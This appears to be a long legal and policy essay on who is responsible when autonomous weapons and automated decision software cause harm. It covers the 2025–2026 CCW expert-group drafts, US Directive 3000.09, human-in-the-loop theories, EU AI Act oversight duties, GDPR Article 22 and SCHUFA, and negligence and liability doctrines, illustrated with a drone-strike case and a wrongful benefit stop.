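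Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey to set how much human control each weapon needs. At the highest level, a human deliberates about each target before attacking it. At the next three levels, in descending order, the human chooses from a list of targets that software has drawn up, approves a target that software has picked, or has only a short time to veto the attack. At the lowest level, the human has no part in it. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose rules that match a level to the weapon's mission, the place where it will operate and the way it works, including whether it can loiter or learn. The higher levels apply by default, and states would have to agree on any exceptions. Defence against incoming missiles is the obvious candidate for an exception, since the targets are objects and a human has only seconds to act. The case for an exception is much weaker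 for a drone that searches for targets over farmland for two hours.

These rules are more specific than a general demand for control, and a military lawyer could check compliance with them. But like the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop", a required level of command doesn't specify what the person knows or how carefully she thinks. If the colonel had approved the strike from a blurred picture of long tubes on a lorry, the rules would have made it easier to blame her but done little to protect the driver.

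### What the law can do about the lorry

Four legal doctrines are supposed to enforce responsibility along the chain of command. Each is hard to apply to the colonel because he neither intended nor foresaw the strike on the lorry.

*Weapons review* comes first. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use, so a drone tested in the desert may pass and still be dangerous among farms. If engineers later retrain its software, the weapon in the field is no longer exactly the one the lawyers approved. Networked weapons are even harder to review. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Aurel Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes sensors, analytical software and launchers that combine differently from one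 engagement to the next, so reviewers can't necessarily know in advance which combination forms the weapon. A review cannot punish anyone, but it can leave a record of the weapon's known limits and of the people who accepted them, which is its main value for responsibility.

*The mental element* is the state of mind that a crime requires. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, directing an attack at civilians is a war crime only if the attacker does it intentionally. Launching an attack that causes excessive civilian harm is a crime only if the attacker knows that it will. The statute's general rule requires intent and knowledge, and a person knows of a consequence if she is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The Court's judges have held that recklessness, or consciously taking an unjustified risk, does not meet this rule. The colonel aimed at rocket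 launchers and believed that the drone would find them, so she has a complete defence even if she was careless.

Other courts have required less. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a general who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. By that standard, a court might convict a colonel who had read that the drone confused pipes with rockets and launched it over the valley anyway. Many armies can also discipline an officer for negligence. But if the test reports contained no warning, there may be nothing to charge her with.

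*Command responsibility* looks better suited to the case, because it reaches commanders who did not intend a crime. A commander is guilty if she knew, or should have known, that forces under her effective control were committing crimes or about to, and she failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. But someone else has to commit the crime, and a drone cannot, because it has no state of mind and no court can try it. The doctrine works well when a sergeant misuses the drone and the colonel knows but does nothing. When every human involved acted in good faith, there is no underlying crime for which the commander could share responsibility. Lawyers could extend the rule by treating the machine as a subordinate, but they would then be applying a standard designed for commanding people, who can understand an order and disobey it.

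*State responsibility* does not require a guilty individual, and a government cannot escape it by saying that a machine fired the weapon. It covers more of the lorry case than the three other doctrines, but it still requires a breach of international law. Under the laws of war, an attack's legality depends on what the attacker could reasonably have known and done beforehand, with allowance for honest mistakes. If the colonel took all feasible precautions, the state may have broken no rule. Even if she did not, the driver's widow usually cannot sue a foreign state over its military operations, and her own government may have no court to go to without the other state's consent. Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts" is meant to help victims like her by making states pay for serious harm without proof of a crime.

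### The United Nations draft of December 2025

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus. In 2023 the parties told a Group of Governmental Experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument", without settling what kind of instrument it would be. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked from a draft that he revised after each round of talks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, gives the version that delegates had provisionally accepted by then. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

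Under its central clause, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for the use and effects of these weapons to comply with international law. To secure that judgement and control, States should ensure that a responsible chain of command operates the weapon and that a human assesses the legal obligations. The people responsible should be able to adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon should not be able to significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. Someone should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to deactivate or destroy itself. Its users should keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

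The colonel complied with much of this by limiting the area, time and type of target, and by intending to hit only military objects. The measures on preparation are more relevant to her case. Before fielding a weapon, states should review its legality, test it in realistic conditions, train its operators and commanders, and try to prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A realistic test in farming country might have revealed the problem with the pipes.

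The draft contains a formula that delegates have used in some form since 2019: states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This removes the machine from Sparrow's list of candidates but leaves open which human is responsible. The clause also covers only people's "decisions with regard to LAWS", not everything the weapon does. The colonel is responsible for the launch, but whether she is responsible for the two deaths still depends on the doctrines that were hard to apply to the lorry.

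The draft uses *must* mostly for duties concerned with violations and their aftermath, and *should* for most of the duties that would give an operator knowledge and control beforehand. States *must* ensure individual accountability, take steps to prevent and suppress violations, and have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents. They *should* provide understandable interfaces, instructions, and training on what the weapon can and cannot do. A state following this wording literally could investigate an operator strictly for misreading a screen that the state had only been encouraged to make readable. The investigation would also be internal. An army judging its own officers can be a forum in Bovens's sense, but the draft gives the victims' families no outside body to approach.

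### What changed by September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. An article in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), compared that report with the chair's June draft and found that delegates had removed many safeguards in the last days. Most of those safeguards were already in the December draft.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Report of 4 September 2026 |
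|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | Use prohibited | Clause removed |
| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain", with narrow exceptions | Clause removed |
| Number of engagements | One of the limits on the operation | Removed |
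| Reviews of later modifications | States "should" carry them out | Removed |
| Legal review of new weapons | States "should" carry it out | "Must", by Türkiye's account of the nearly final text |

The deleted clause on unforeseeable effects matters most for the chain of command because it stated the condition on which a commander's responsibility depends. According to 한겨레21, Israel objected that the law requires only a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the available information, and does not make a weapon's use depend on foreseeing its effects. The United States considered the clause redundant because another paragraph already required lawful use. Austria answered that the clause had been in the text for a long time without objection. Additional Protocol I still prohibits its parties from using weapons whose effects they cannot limit as the protocol requires, but governments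 no longer have an agreed sentence that applies this rule to autonomous weapons.

Delegates also dropped a demand, added to the text after December, that the workings of these weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Russia, India and Israel said some terms were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions, and explained traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye called absolute predictability unrealistic for learning systems, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for that. Moon Ah-young of the peace group PEACEMOMO, who watched the talks, told the magazine that the deletion makes it harder to work out afterwards what went wrong. Without such records, the colonel's superiors might never learn that the drone had mistaken pipes for rockets.

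한겨레21 lists the ban on a weapon changing its own mission among the deletions, but some language on the subject may have survived. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye was still giving its interpretation of a paragraph about human-authorised mission parameters.

In a meeting transcript from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained why he had removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because the word implies a treaty. He thought "should" might weaken duties that states already had, so he left the matter to future negotiations. The text kept "must" elsewhere, but in the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye's delegate said that every "must" reflected existing obligations and applied to each state only as far as that state was already bound. Türkiye is not a party to Additional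 Protocol I, so on its reading, the change from "should" to "must" for legal reviews gives it no new duty.

The report also defines the weapons it covers as combinations of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. Before the adoption, the chair recorded how the group understood this definition. If soldiers pick out a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the target themselves. But if they name a class of objects and the weapon decides which ones to attack, the weapon meets the definition, as the colonel's drone would. The definition excludes software that proposes targets for an officer to approve, though Wood thinks such software can leave the officer with less control than an unsupervised weapon.

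### Control, judgement or command

The reversal of "human judgement and control" took up much of the final week. Pakistan had explained in 2025 that judgement means deciding matters such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Control is the ability to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target.

In the United Nations transcript of the debate, Israel argued that joining the terms under the word "human" invites people to read them as a demand for continuous supervision. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and no person could intervene meaningfully. Britain preferred the new word order because direct human control of a machine is only one of the many means by which commanders control armed forces. Its delegate said that what matters is that human judgement implements the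 law. Portugal, by contrast, worried that "control" without "human" in front of it might not be human. Panama said that human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible for a violation.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, took a position between these camps. It told delegates that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. This answers Singapore's point, since a ship's captain can control the effects of an air-defence system by deciding when to switch it on and which part of the sky it covers. The ICRC added that the measures for achieving such control are a minimum and cannot be optional. Canada disagreed, saying it did not regard these measures as existing or cumulative obligations.

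United States policy has long avoided the word "control". Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The version of 25 January 2023, which Sari (2026) cites in a working paper on target selection, requires realistic testing but not a human in the loop. Weapons must complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Exceptions include some supervised systems for defending bases and ships. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them.

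The directive is the most developed form of the chain-of-command view. It has named officials at each stage, and an investigator could use their approvals to find out who accepted which risk. Its weak point is the word "appropriate", which the department interprets for itself. The directive is also a policy, so the department can change it, and a foreign victim cannot enforce it.

Kate Devitt proposes replacing the idea of control with command. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), she compares an autonomous weapon on a mission to a patient who can no longer speak for herself. Patients can write an advance care directive, which tells doctors what to do in situations the patient will be unable to judge. Devitt suggests that commanders, after slow deliberation, write an "advance control directive" to authorise a weapon's actions in operations that will run too fast or too long for human attention.

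"Command" describes what the colonel does more accurately, since she gives an order and then waits. A written directive would also show what she had considered and authorised. But an advance care directive binds the patient who signed it, while the colonel's would endanger people who had not consented, such as the lorry driver. Human subordinates can also notice when an order no longer fits the situation. A commander can't rely on that when she launches a drone, so she needs to foresee more than when she gives orders to soldiers.

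### A treaty, or the law that exists

The September report went to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November. Before the conference, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than seventy governments willing to use the group's text as a basis for negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes how the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed talks in October to produce a "draft protocol" by 2028. A protocol would bind the states that joined it.

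The conference kept his timetable but did not commit to a protocol. According to the legal news service Jurist, delegates gave the Group of Governmental Experts a mandate to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only at the end whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, had ruled out a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

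The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate accepted that human control is important for complying with the law but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. He also expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war. Russia's argument is a serious one, because the duties to spare civilians and take precautions apply whatever the technology, and a rule written for today's machines could prohibit a later one that distinguishes pipes from rockets better than a frightened soldier does.

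Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that want a binding protocol. Austria had warned in September that differing national interpretations could undermine the law, and the disagreement over "must" gives some support to that concern. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument.

The ICRC wants a treaty to go beyond existing law. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions to the text. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not put civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers at significant risk. The other would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A bus carrying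 troops when a weapon is launched may be carrying schoolchildren by the time the weapon arrives, and the weapon might not detect the change. After the conference, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) repeated the call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

The ICRC's second rule might not have saved the lorry driver, because the colonel did restrict her drone to rocket launchers. The December draft would not have made her easier to convict either. Under the draft, states are to ensure individual accountability "in accordance with their obligations" under the existing laws of war, but there is no new offence of recklessly launching a weapon. The claim that existing law suffices is therefore weakest on criminal responsibility, but the draft, which treaty supporters hoped to build on, would not fix that. It would help earlier, through tests, limits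 and training that make a mistaken strike less likely and leave a commander with fewer excuses if one happens.

Outside the Convention, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke quotes China's account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Involvement is a weaker standard than control, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is involved in a decision without controlling it. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

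## Legal duties on those who set up human oversight

An army has a chain of command in which to look for a responsible officer, but a welfare office or bank that buys decision-making software usually has nothing similar. Lawmakers have often required only that a person take part in each decision. Critics say these rules target the wrong party. The person involved rarely chose the software, the workload or the time allowed for each case, so the critics would put legal duties on the organisations that did.

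Suppose a city buys software that checks claims for housing benefit and recommends which payments to stop. A person must approve each stop, and the city gives the job to a caseworker, Jonas. He receives ninety recommendations a day, so he has five minutes for each. He sees a risk score but no reasons for it. One recommendation is to stop payments to Leila, a cleaner. Her employer has changed payroll companies, and the software has counted her wages twice. Jonas approves the stop, and Leila falls behind with her rent.

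### What the person is there to do

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that rule-makers who require human involvement rarely specify the human's role. It identifies nine possible roles, and one person can fill several at once.

| Role | What Jonas would be there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch recommendations that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the case |
| Resilience | Keep the office working when the software breaks down |
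| Justificatory | Give claimants reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Ensure that a fellow human being considers each claimant |
| Accountability | Bear the liability or blame for a bad decision |
| Stand-in | Show that the city has done something about the risks |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job that the software might have replaced |
| Interface | Enter claimants' details and pass on the results |

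These roles call for different powers. Jonas can't correct an error unless he can change the result. To give reasons, he needs to understand how the software reached its recommendation, but he doesn't need the power to change it. If the city mainly wants someone to absorb liability, his presence may be enough, even if he has no power. Few organisations would admit to wanting this, so Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators make designers state the role in advance. They propose fining designers who refuse or misdescribe the role, or presuming bad faith. An inspector could then check whether Jonas's job fits its stated purpose.

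### The trouble with dividing tasks by strengths

The usual argument for a human in the loop is that people handle unusual situations well and machines are fast and consistent, so each should do what it does best. Engineers call this approach MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". Crootof and colleagues call it a trap, because automation also changes the work left to the human. Jonas, who used to gather the facts of a claim and assess them, now checks an assessment of facts he didn't gather, which may well be harder.

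In 2017 the destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The captain had learned to distrust a new navigation system and ran it in manual mode, unaware that this removed several safeguards. Two helmsmen then lost track of which station was steering, because the screen showed this in tiny type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

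Adding a person can still help. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages with no human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Among cases that a human had reviewed, 44% were wrong, which is lower but still a high error rate. The comparison is rough, since the reviewers may have seen different kinds of cases.

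Crootof and colleagues therefore want regulators to govern the whole arrangement, including the interface, the training and the employer's incentives. Their best model is the American regulation of systems that stop trains automatically. Designers must keep the operator involved for at least thirty minutes at a time, warn her before she has to act and explain why the automation acted as it did. They may use no more than seven colours in the system's messages. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that someone can later check them against experience. Under a similar rule, Jonas's employer would have to record its belief that a caseworker can check a claim in five minutes, and then find out whether that was true.

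Even with a good interface, incentives can discourage people from overruling a system. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before prescribing controlled drugs such as opioids. The company behind the risk score insists that it does not replace the doctor's diagnosis, but doctors who overrule the score risk prosecution, and only the authorities who created that risk can remove it.

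Rules as detailed as the railway ones are expensive, and Crootof and colleagues accept that audits of the software, or a right to contest its decisions, will sometimes do more good than a human in the loop. Their examples also come from fields where failure is easy to recognise. A railway inspector can count collisions, but it's much less clear how an inspector of Jonas's office would measure whether he was protecting claimants' dignity.

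### Justify the software, then test the oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restrict only decisions made entirely by software, others stress the discretion of officials, and the strictest require "meaningful" human input. Green objects that most research suggests people can't do the checking these policies assume. Green also argues that the policies make bad software look acceptable, because an agency can praise its accuracy and then point to the human whenever anyone complains.

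In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. As Green reads the ruling, judges may do this only if the scores do not alter the sentences they impose, which leaves them no reason to look at the scores.

Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to publish a written justification before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. Some uses would be forbidden, and Green gives police facial recognition as a candidate. For other uses, the agency would assess how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make most of the decisions when the task needed little judgement, while humans would decide alone if the task needed a lot of judgement and the algorithm was untrustworthy. In mixed cases humans would decide by default, and the agency could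 bring in the algorithm only if research showed that it improved their decisions.

The agency would also have to test the oversight, first on laypeople in a laboratory and then on the practitioners who would do it. Jonas's employer could hide known errors among ninety recommendations and count how many the caseworkers caught in a day. If the caseworkers missed most of the errors, the city could not present their approval as a safeguard. After adoption, the city would keep tracking when staff overrode the software.

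A public body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. If harm occurred, critics could ask why the agency adopted the software at all, as well as whether an official checked it properly. Green would not give overseers complete immunity, but would make their accountability depend on whether they could reasonably be expected to do the task.

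This proposal is the most demanding of its kind, and the testing is its best part. But caseworkers who know they are in an experiment may check more carefully than they normally would, and an elected council can approve a bad system. Private banks also have no obvious equivalent to the public vote.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for the provider that supplies a high-risk system and the deployer that uses it. The Act's high-risk list includes software that helps a public authority grant or revoke benefits. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text as lawmakers amended it in July 2026.

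Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the design must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

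The provider must supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, foreseeable risks and oversight measures. For systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Governments can waive this two-person requirement for police, migration and border work if they consider it disproportionate.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

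The duty to assign qualified people partly answers a criticism of the 2021 draft by Crootof and colleagues. They objected that the draft required deployers to follow the provider's instructions but gave them no oversight duties of their own, so nobody was responsible for the human and the machine together. The final text still has no explicit rule on workload or fatigue, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A regulator could decide that "necessary support" includes enough time to read a file. In that case, the city may have broken Article 26 by giving Jonas ninety claims a day, and the provider may have broken Article 14 by showing him a score he had no way to interpret.

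High-risk systems must record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the Act specifies that the log must name the people who checked the results. The benefit software's log might therefore show that someone approved the stop, but not who approved it or whether he opened the file. Six months is also short, since Leila may need longer to find a lawyer.

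A provider or deployer that breaks these duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures. The Council of the European Union (2026) published an amending text that extends this lower limit to somewhat larger firms, called "small mid-caps". National authorities enforce most of the rules, but the European Commission's AI Office alone enforces them for certain systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company or corporate group. Each member state decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so Jonas's employer might face no fine.

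None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as the benefit software, from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

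Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a stand-alone system already on the market by the deadline is exempt from the requirements unless someone substantially modifies it later. If the system is meant for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it is unmodified. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and doesn't change its design might never have to comply.

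The amendment also affects Amira, the delivery-robot supervisor. It moves machinery out of the Act's main regime and requires the Commission to write equivalent safety requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028. Under the Council of the European Union's text, those requirements must reflect the Act's rules on design (including Article 14), quality management, logs and incidents, but Article 26 is not listed. If the robots count as machinery, their maker will have to design them for effective oversight, but the AI Act may never oblige Amira's employer to give her enough training or support.

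### When data protection law treats a decision as automated

European data protection law has a test for whether human involvement is real. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a statute authorises with suitable safeguards. An organisation could try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve", so European regulators said in 2018 guidelines that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

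The European Court of Justice took a stricter view in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. The agency said it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants could be left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency could claim it had made no decision.

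The ruling focuses on what the human does with the output, so an organisation can't settle who decides just by naming a reviewer. If Jonas and his colleagues approve 99% of the recommendations, that is evidence that the software decides, even if their job descriptions assign the decision to them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the software might be right 99% of the time, and the court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong".

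In February 2025 the same court ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she could demand an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

Britain has since changed its version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act also permits many more automated decisions than before, if people can obtain human intervention and contest the result. Britain's data protection regulator has long said in its guidance that reviewers must take an active part and be able to go against the system's recommendation.

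### Three depths of involvement

The word "meaningful" is still vague, and *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tries to make it more precise. It borrows from computability theory, which studies machines that can send a question to an "oracle" and continue with the answer. In the paper's model, the software is the machine and the person is the oracle. Here *x* stands for Leila's claim and *f* for the way a particular person answers questions.

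- **Trivial monitoring.** The software works out a result from *x* on its own, and the person can only let it through or halt the process. Everyone who lets it through gets the same result. (Mathematicians would say that the software computes a total function.)
- **Endpoint action.** The software turns the claim into one question, *q(x)*, and the person's answer, *f(q(x))*, is the final result. This is a many-one reduction.
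- **Involved interaction.** The software asks several questions, each of which can depend on earlier answers, and nobody fixes their number in advance. This is a Turing reduction.

A question counts only if different answers leave different sets of results possible, so a company can't deepen human involvement by adding pointless prompts. Some exchanges can be rearranged without changing what they compute. For example, twenty yes-or-no questions are equivalent to one choice from 2²⁰ options, but no human could use a list of over a million entries.

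Jonas is a trivial monitor because he can only accept or reject what the software proposes. If he could choose between stopping the payment, reducing it and asking Leila for documents, his role would count as endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the software might have asked him whether two payroll records belonged to the same job, and he would have had a good chance of catching the error. Chiodo and colleagues think that the GDPR generally rules out trivial monitoring for significant decisions, and that regulators currently accept endpoint action as meaningful. They prefer involved interaction because each question reveals something about how the software is reaching its result.

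The model is more useful for describing a design than for judging it. Jonas would still count as a trivial monitor if he could only veto a stop, even though his veto would have kept Leila's rent paid. The model also can't distinguish a careful reviewer from one who always says yes, because *f* can be any pattern of answers. Chiodo and colleagues interpret the SCHUFA case as an endpoint action that had reverted to trivial monitoring, and they suggest that more interaction would have prevented this. But more questions would not have helped much if the bank's staff had kept following the score. Chiodo and colleagues recognise that long exchanges can tire people and hide superficial engagement.

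They also consider one trade-off unavoidable. A long exchange makes the result easier to explain but makes it harder to tell which answer, from the person or the machine, caused a bad result. With a single approval at the end, the person's contribution is obvious but the software's reasoning stays hidden. The trade-off may be milder than they suggest. If the software is deterministic and the log is complete, investigators can change one answer and run the process again, at least until the software asks a question that nobody answered the first time. A person's contribution can also be easy to identify without being at fault. Jonas's approval is the most visible human act in Leila's case, but it may be among the least blameworthy.

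Chiodo and colleagues argue that the law makes scapegoats of people in this position. Their main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car warned its safety driver only 0.2 seconds before impact, yet she faced criminal charges, while they say the law did not hold the company accountable at all. Their claim holds for criminal prosecution but is too strong overall, since Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

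Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts learn from British asbestos cases when nobody can trace a harm to a single decision. Workers had developed a fatal cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and no one could show whose fibres had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Parliament reversed that part of the ruling within months and let victims of the disease recover full damages from any one employer, since some of the others had gone out of business. The later rule would also better protect people harmed by software, because software suppliers go bankrupt too.

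### What care the overseer and the employer owe

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. A court would normally judge Jonas by what a reasonable caseworker would have done with his training, information and time. He was probably careless if he approved the stop without opening Leila's file, but probably not if he spent his five minutes on the file and the payroll error was not visible there. The city can be negligent through its own conduct even if Jonas did everything right.

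Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, analyses such cases with a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose another caseworker would cost the city €60,000 a year and, by halving Jonas's workload, prevent 150 wrongful stops that would each cost a claimant €1,000 on average. The city would avoid an expected loss of €150,000 by spending €60,000, so it is negligent if it does not hire someone. Jonas can't hire anyone himself. He could slow down only by missing his targets, and the formula doesn't cover who should protect him from his manager if he does.

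The calculation becomes harder if no amount of effort would let the overseer do the job. Htin imagines a hospital that uses AI to find tumours from patterns in a scan that no human eye can see. The burden of checking each result is practically infinite, so on a simple reading of the formula neither the doctor nor anyone else is negligent. Matthias's lung-cancer program raised the same problem. But the hospital could take other precautions. It could order a biopsy before surgery, test the program on patients whose outcomes it knows, or decline to use it. Each of these carries a finite burden, and the hospital is better placed than the doctor to choose between them.

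Htin would make the employer's duty more specific. A deployer would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the job around human abilities. A court system, for example, might make judges record their reasoning before they see a risk score. Hospitals would have to train staff in simulations where the AI fails. If a system caused a harm nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. These are one lawyer's proposals, which courts are not bound to adopt. Their advantage is that employers would have definite steps to take before an accident, whereas what counts as "reasonable care" often becomes clear only afterwards.

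### Compliance on paper and compensation in court

Organisations can meet their duties on paper without making oversight effective. A provider might try to satisfy the requirement on automation bias with a warning in the manual, and a deployer might record a half-hour video as training. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider assesses its own compliance before selling the product. The Act requires public bodies to describe their oversight measures in an impact assessment, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires anyone to test whether overseers catch errors, as Green's experiments would.

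Htin's reliance on recognised standards carries a similar risk, and Texas already protects developers who follow one. A company could then have complete paperwork even though its overseer has no time to think. Paperwork can still help. If a manager at the city has to sign a statement that one caseworker can safely check ninety claims a day, the manager may hesitate before signing, and Leila's lawyer will know whom to question.

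A more serious weakness is that the AI Act gives victims no claim for damages of their own, and the state keeps any fine. Leila could complain to the supervising authority and ask the city to explain the software's part in its decision, but neither step would cover her rent arrears. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts hearing damages claims presume, in some cases, that a breach of the Act's oversight duties caused the harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

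That leaves Leila with national negligence law, where she would have to prove that the city owed her a duty of care and that a proper review would have caught the mistake. Many legal systems also compensate lost money less readily than physical injury. Product liability does not require proof of carelessness, but it mainly covers injury and property damage.

Her best claim may come from the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation for harm caused by a breach of its rules, including distress. She would argue that Jonas's approval was a formality, that the software had really made the decision, and that no statute authorised this. The pedestrian whom Amira's robot hit cannot argue this, because his claim is for a broken wrist and does not concern a decision about his personal data. Even if Amira's employer gave her an impossible job, he still needs a legal rule that makes someone pay for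 his injury.

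## Liability that does not depend on control

If nobody else pays for the pedestrian's broken wrist, he bears the medical bills and lost wages himself. A negligence claim would draw him into an argument about what the company should have known about learned shortcuts and how many robots one person can watch. Lawmakers can avoid that argument by deciding before any accident who will pay, even if that party was not at the controls. They already do this for defective goods, employees' mistakes and, in many countries, car accidents.

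### Why someone should pay for what they did not control

Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, give three grounds for making someone liable: the person was at fault, was well placed to prevent the harm, or benefits from the activity that caused it. Legislators seldom rely openly on benefit, but Custers and colleagues expect it to matter more for highly autonomous machines, because the people who build and use them may be unable to prevent harms they could not foresee.

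On this view, the delivery company should pay because it keeps the savings from replacing couriers with robots. It chose to run robots on that street, though it had no control over the robot in the last second before the accident. Custers and colleagues insist that even liability based on benefit assumes some influence like that choice. The influence can come long before the accident and need not extend to the particular thing that went wrong.

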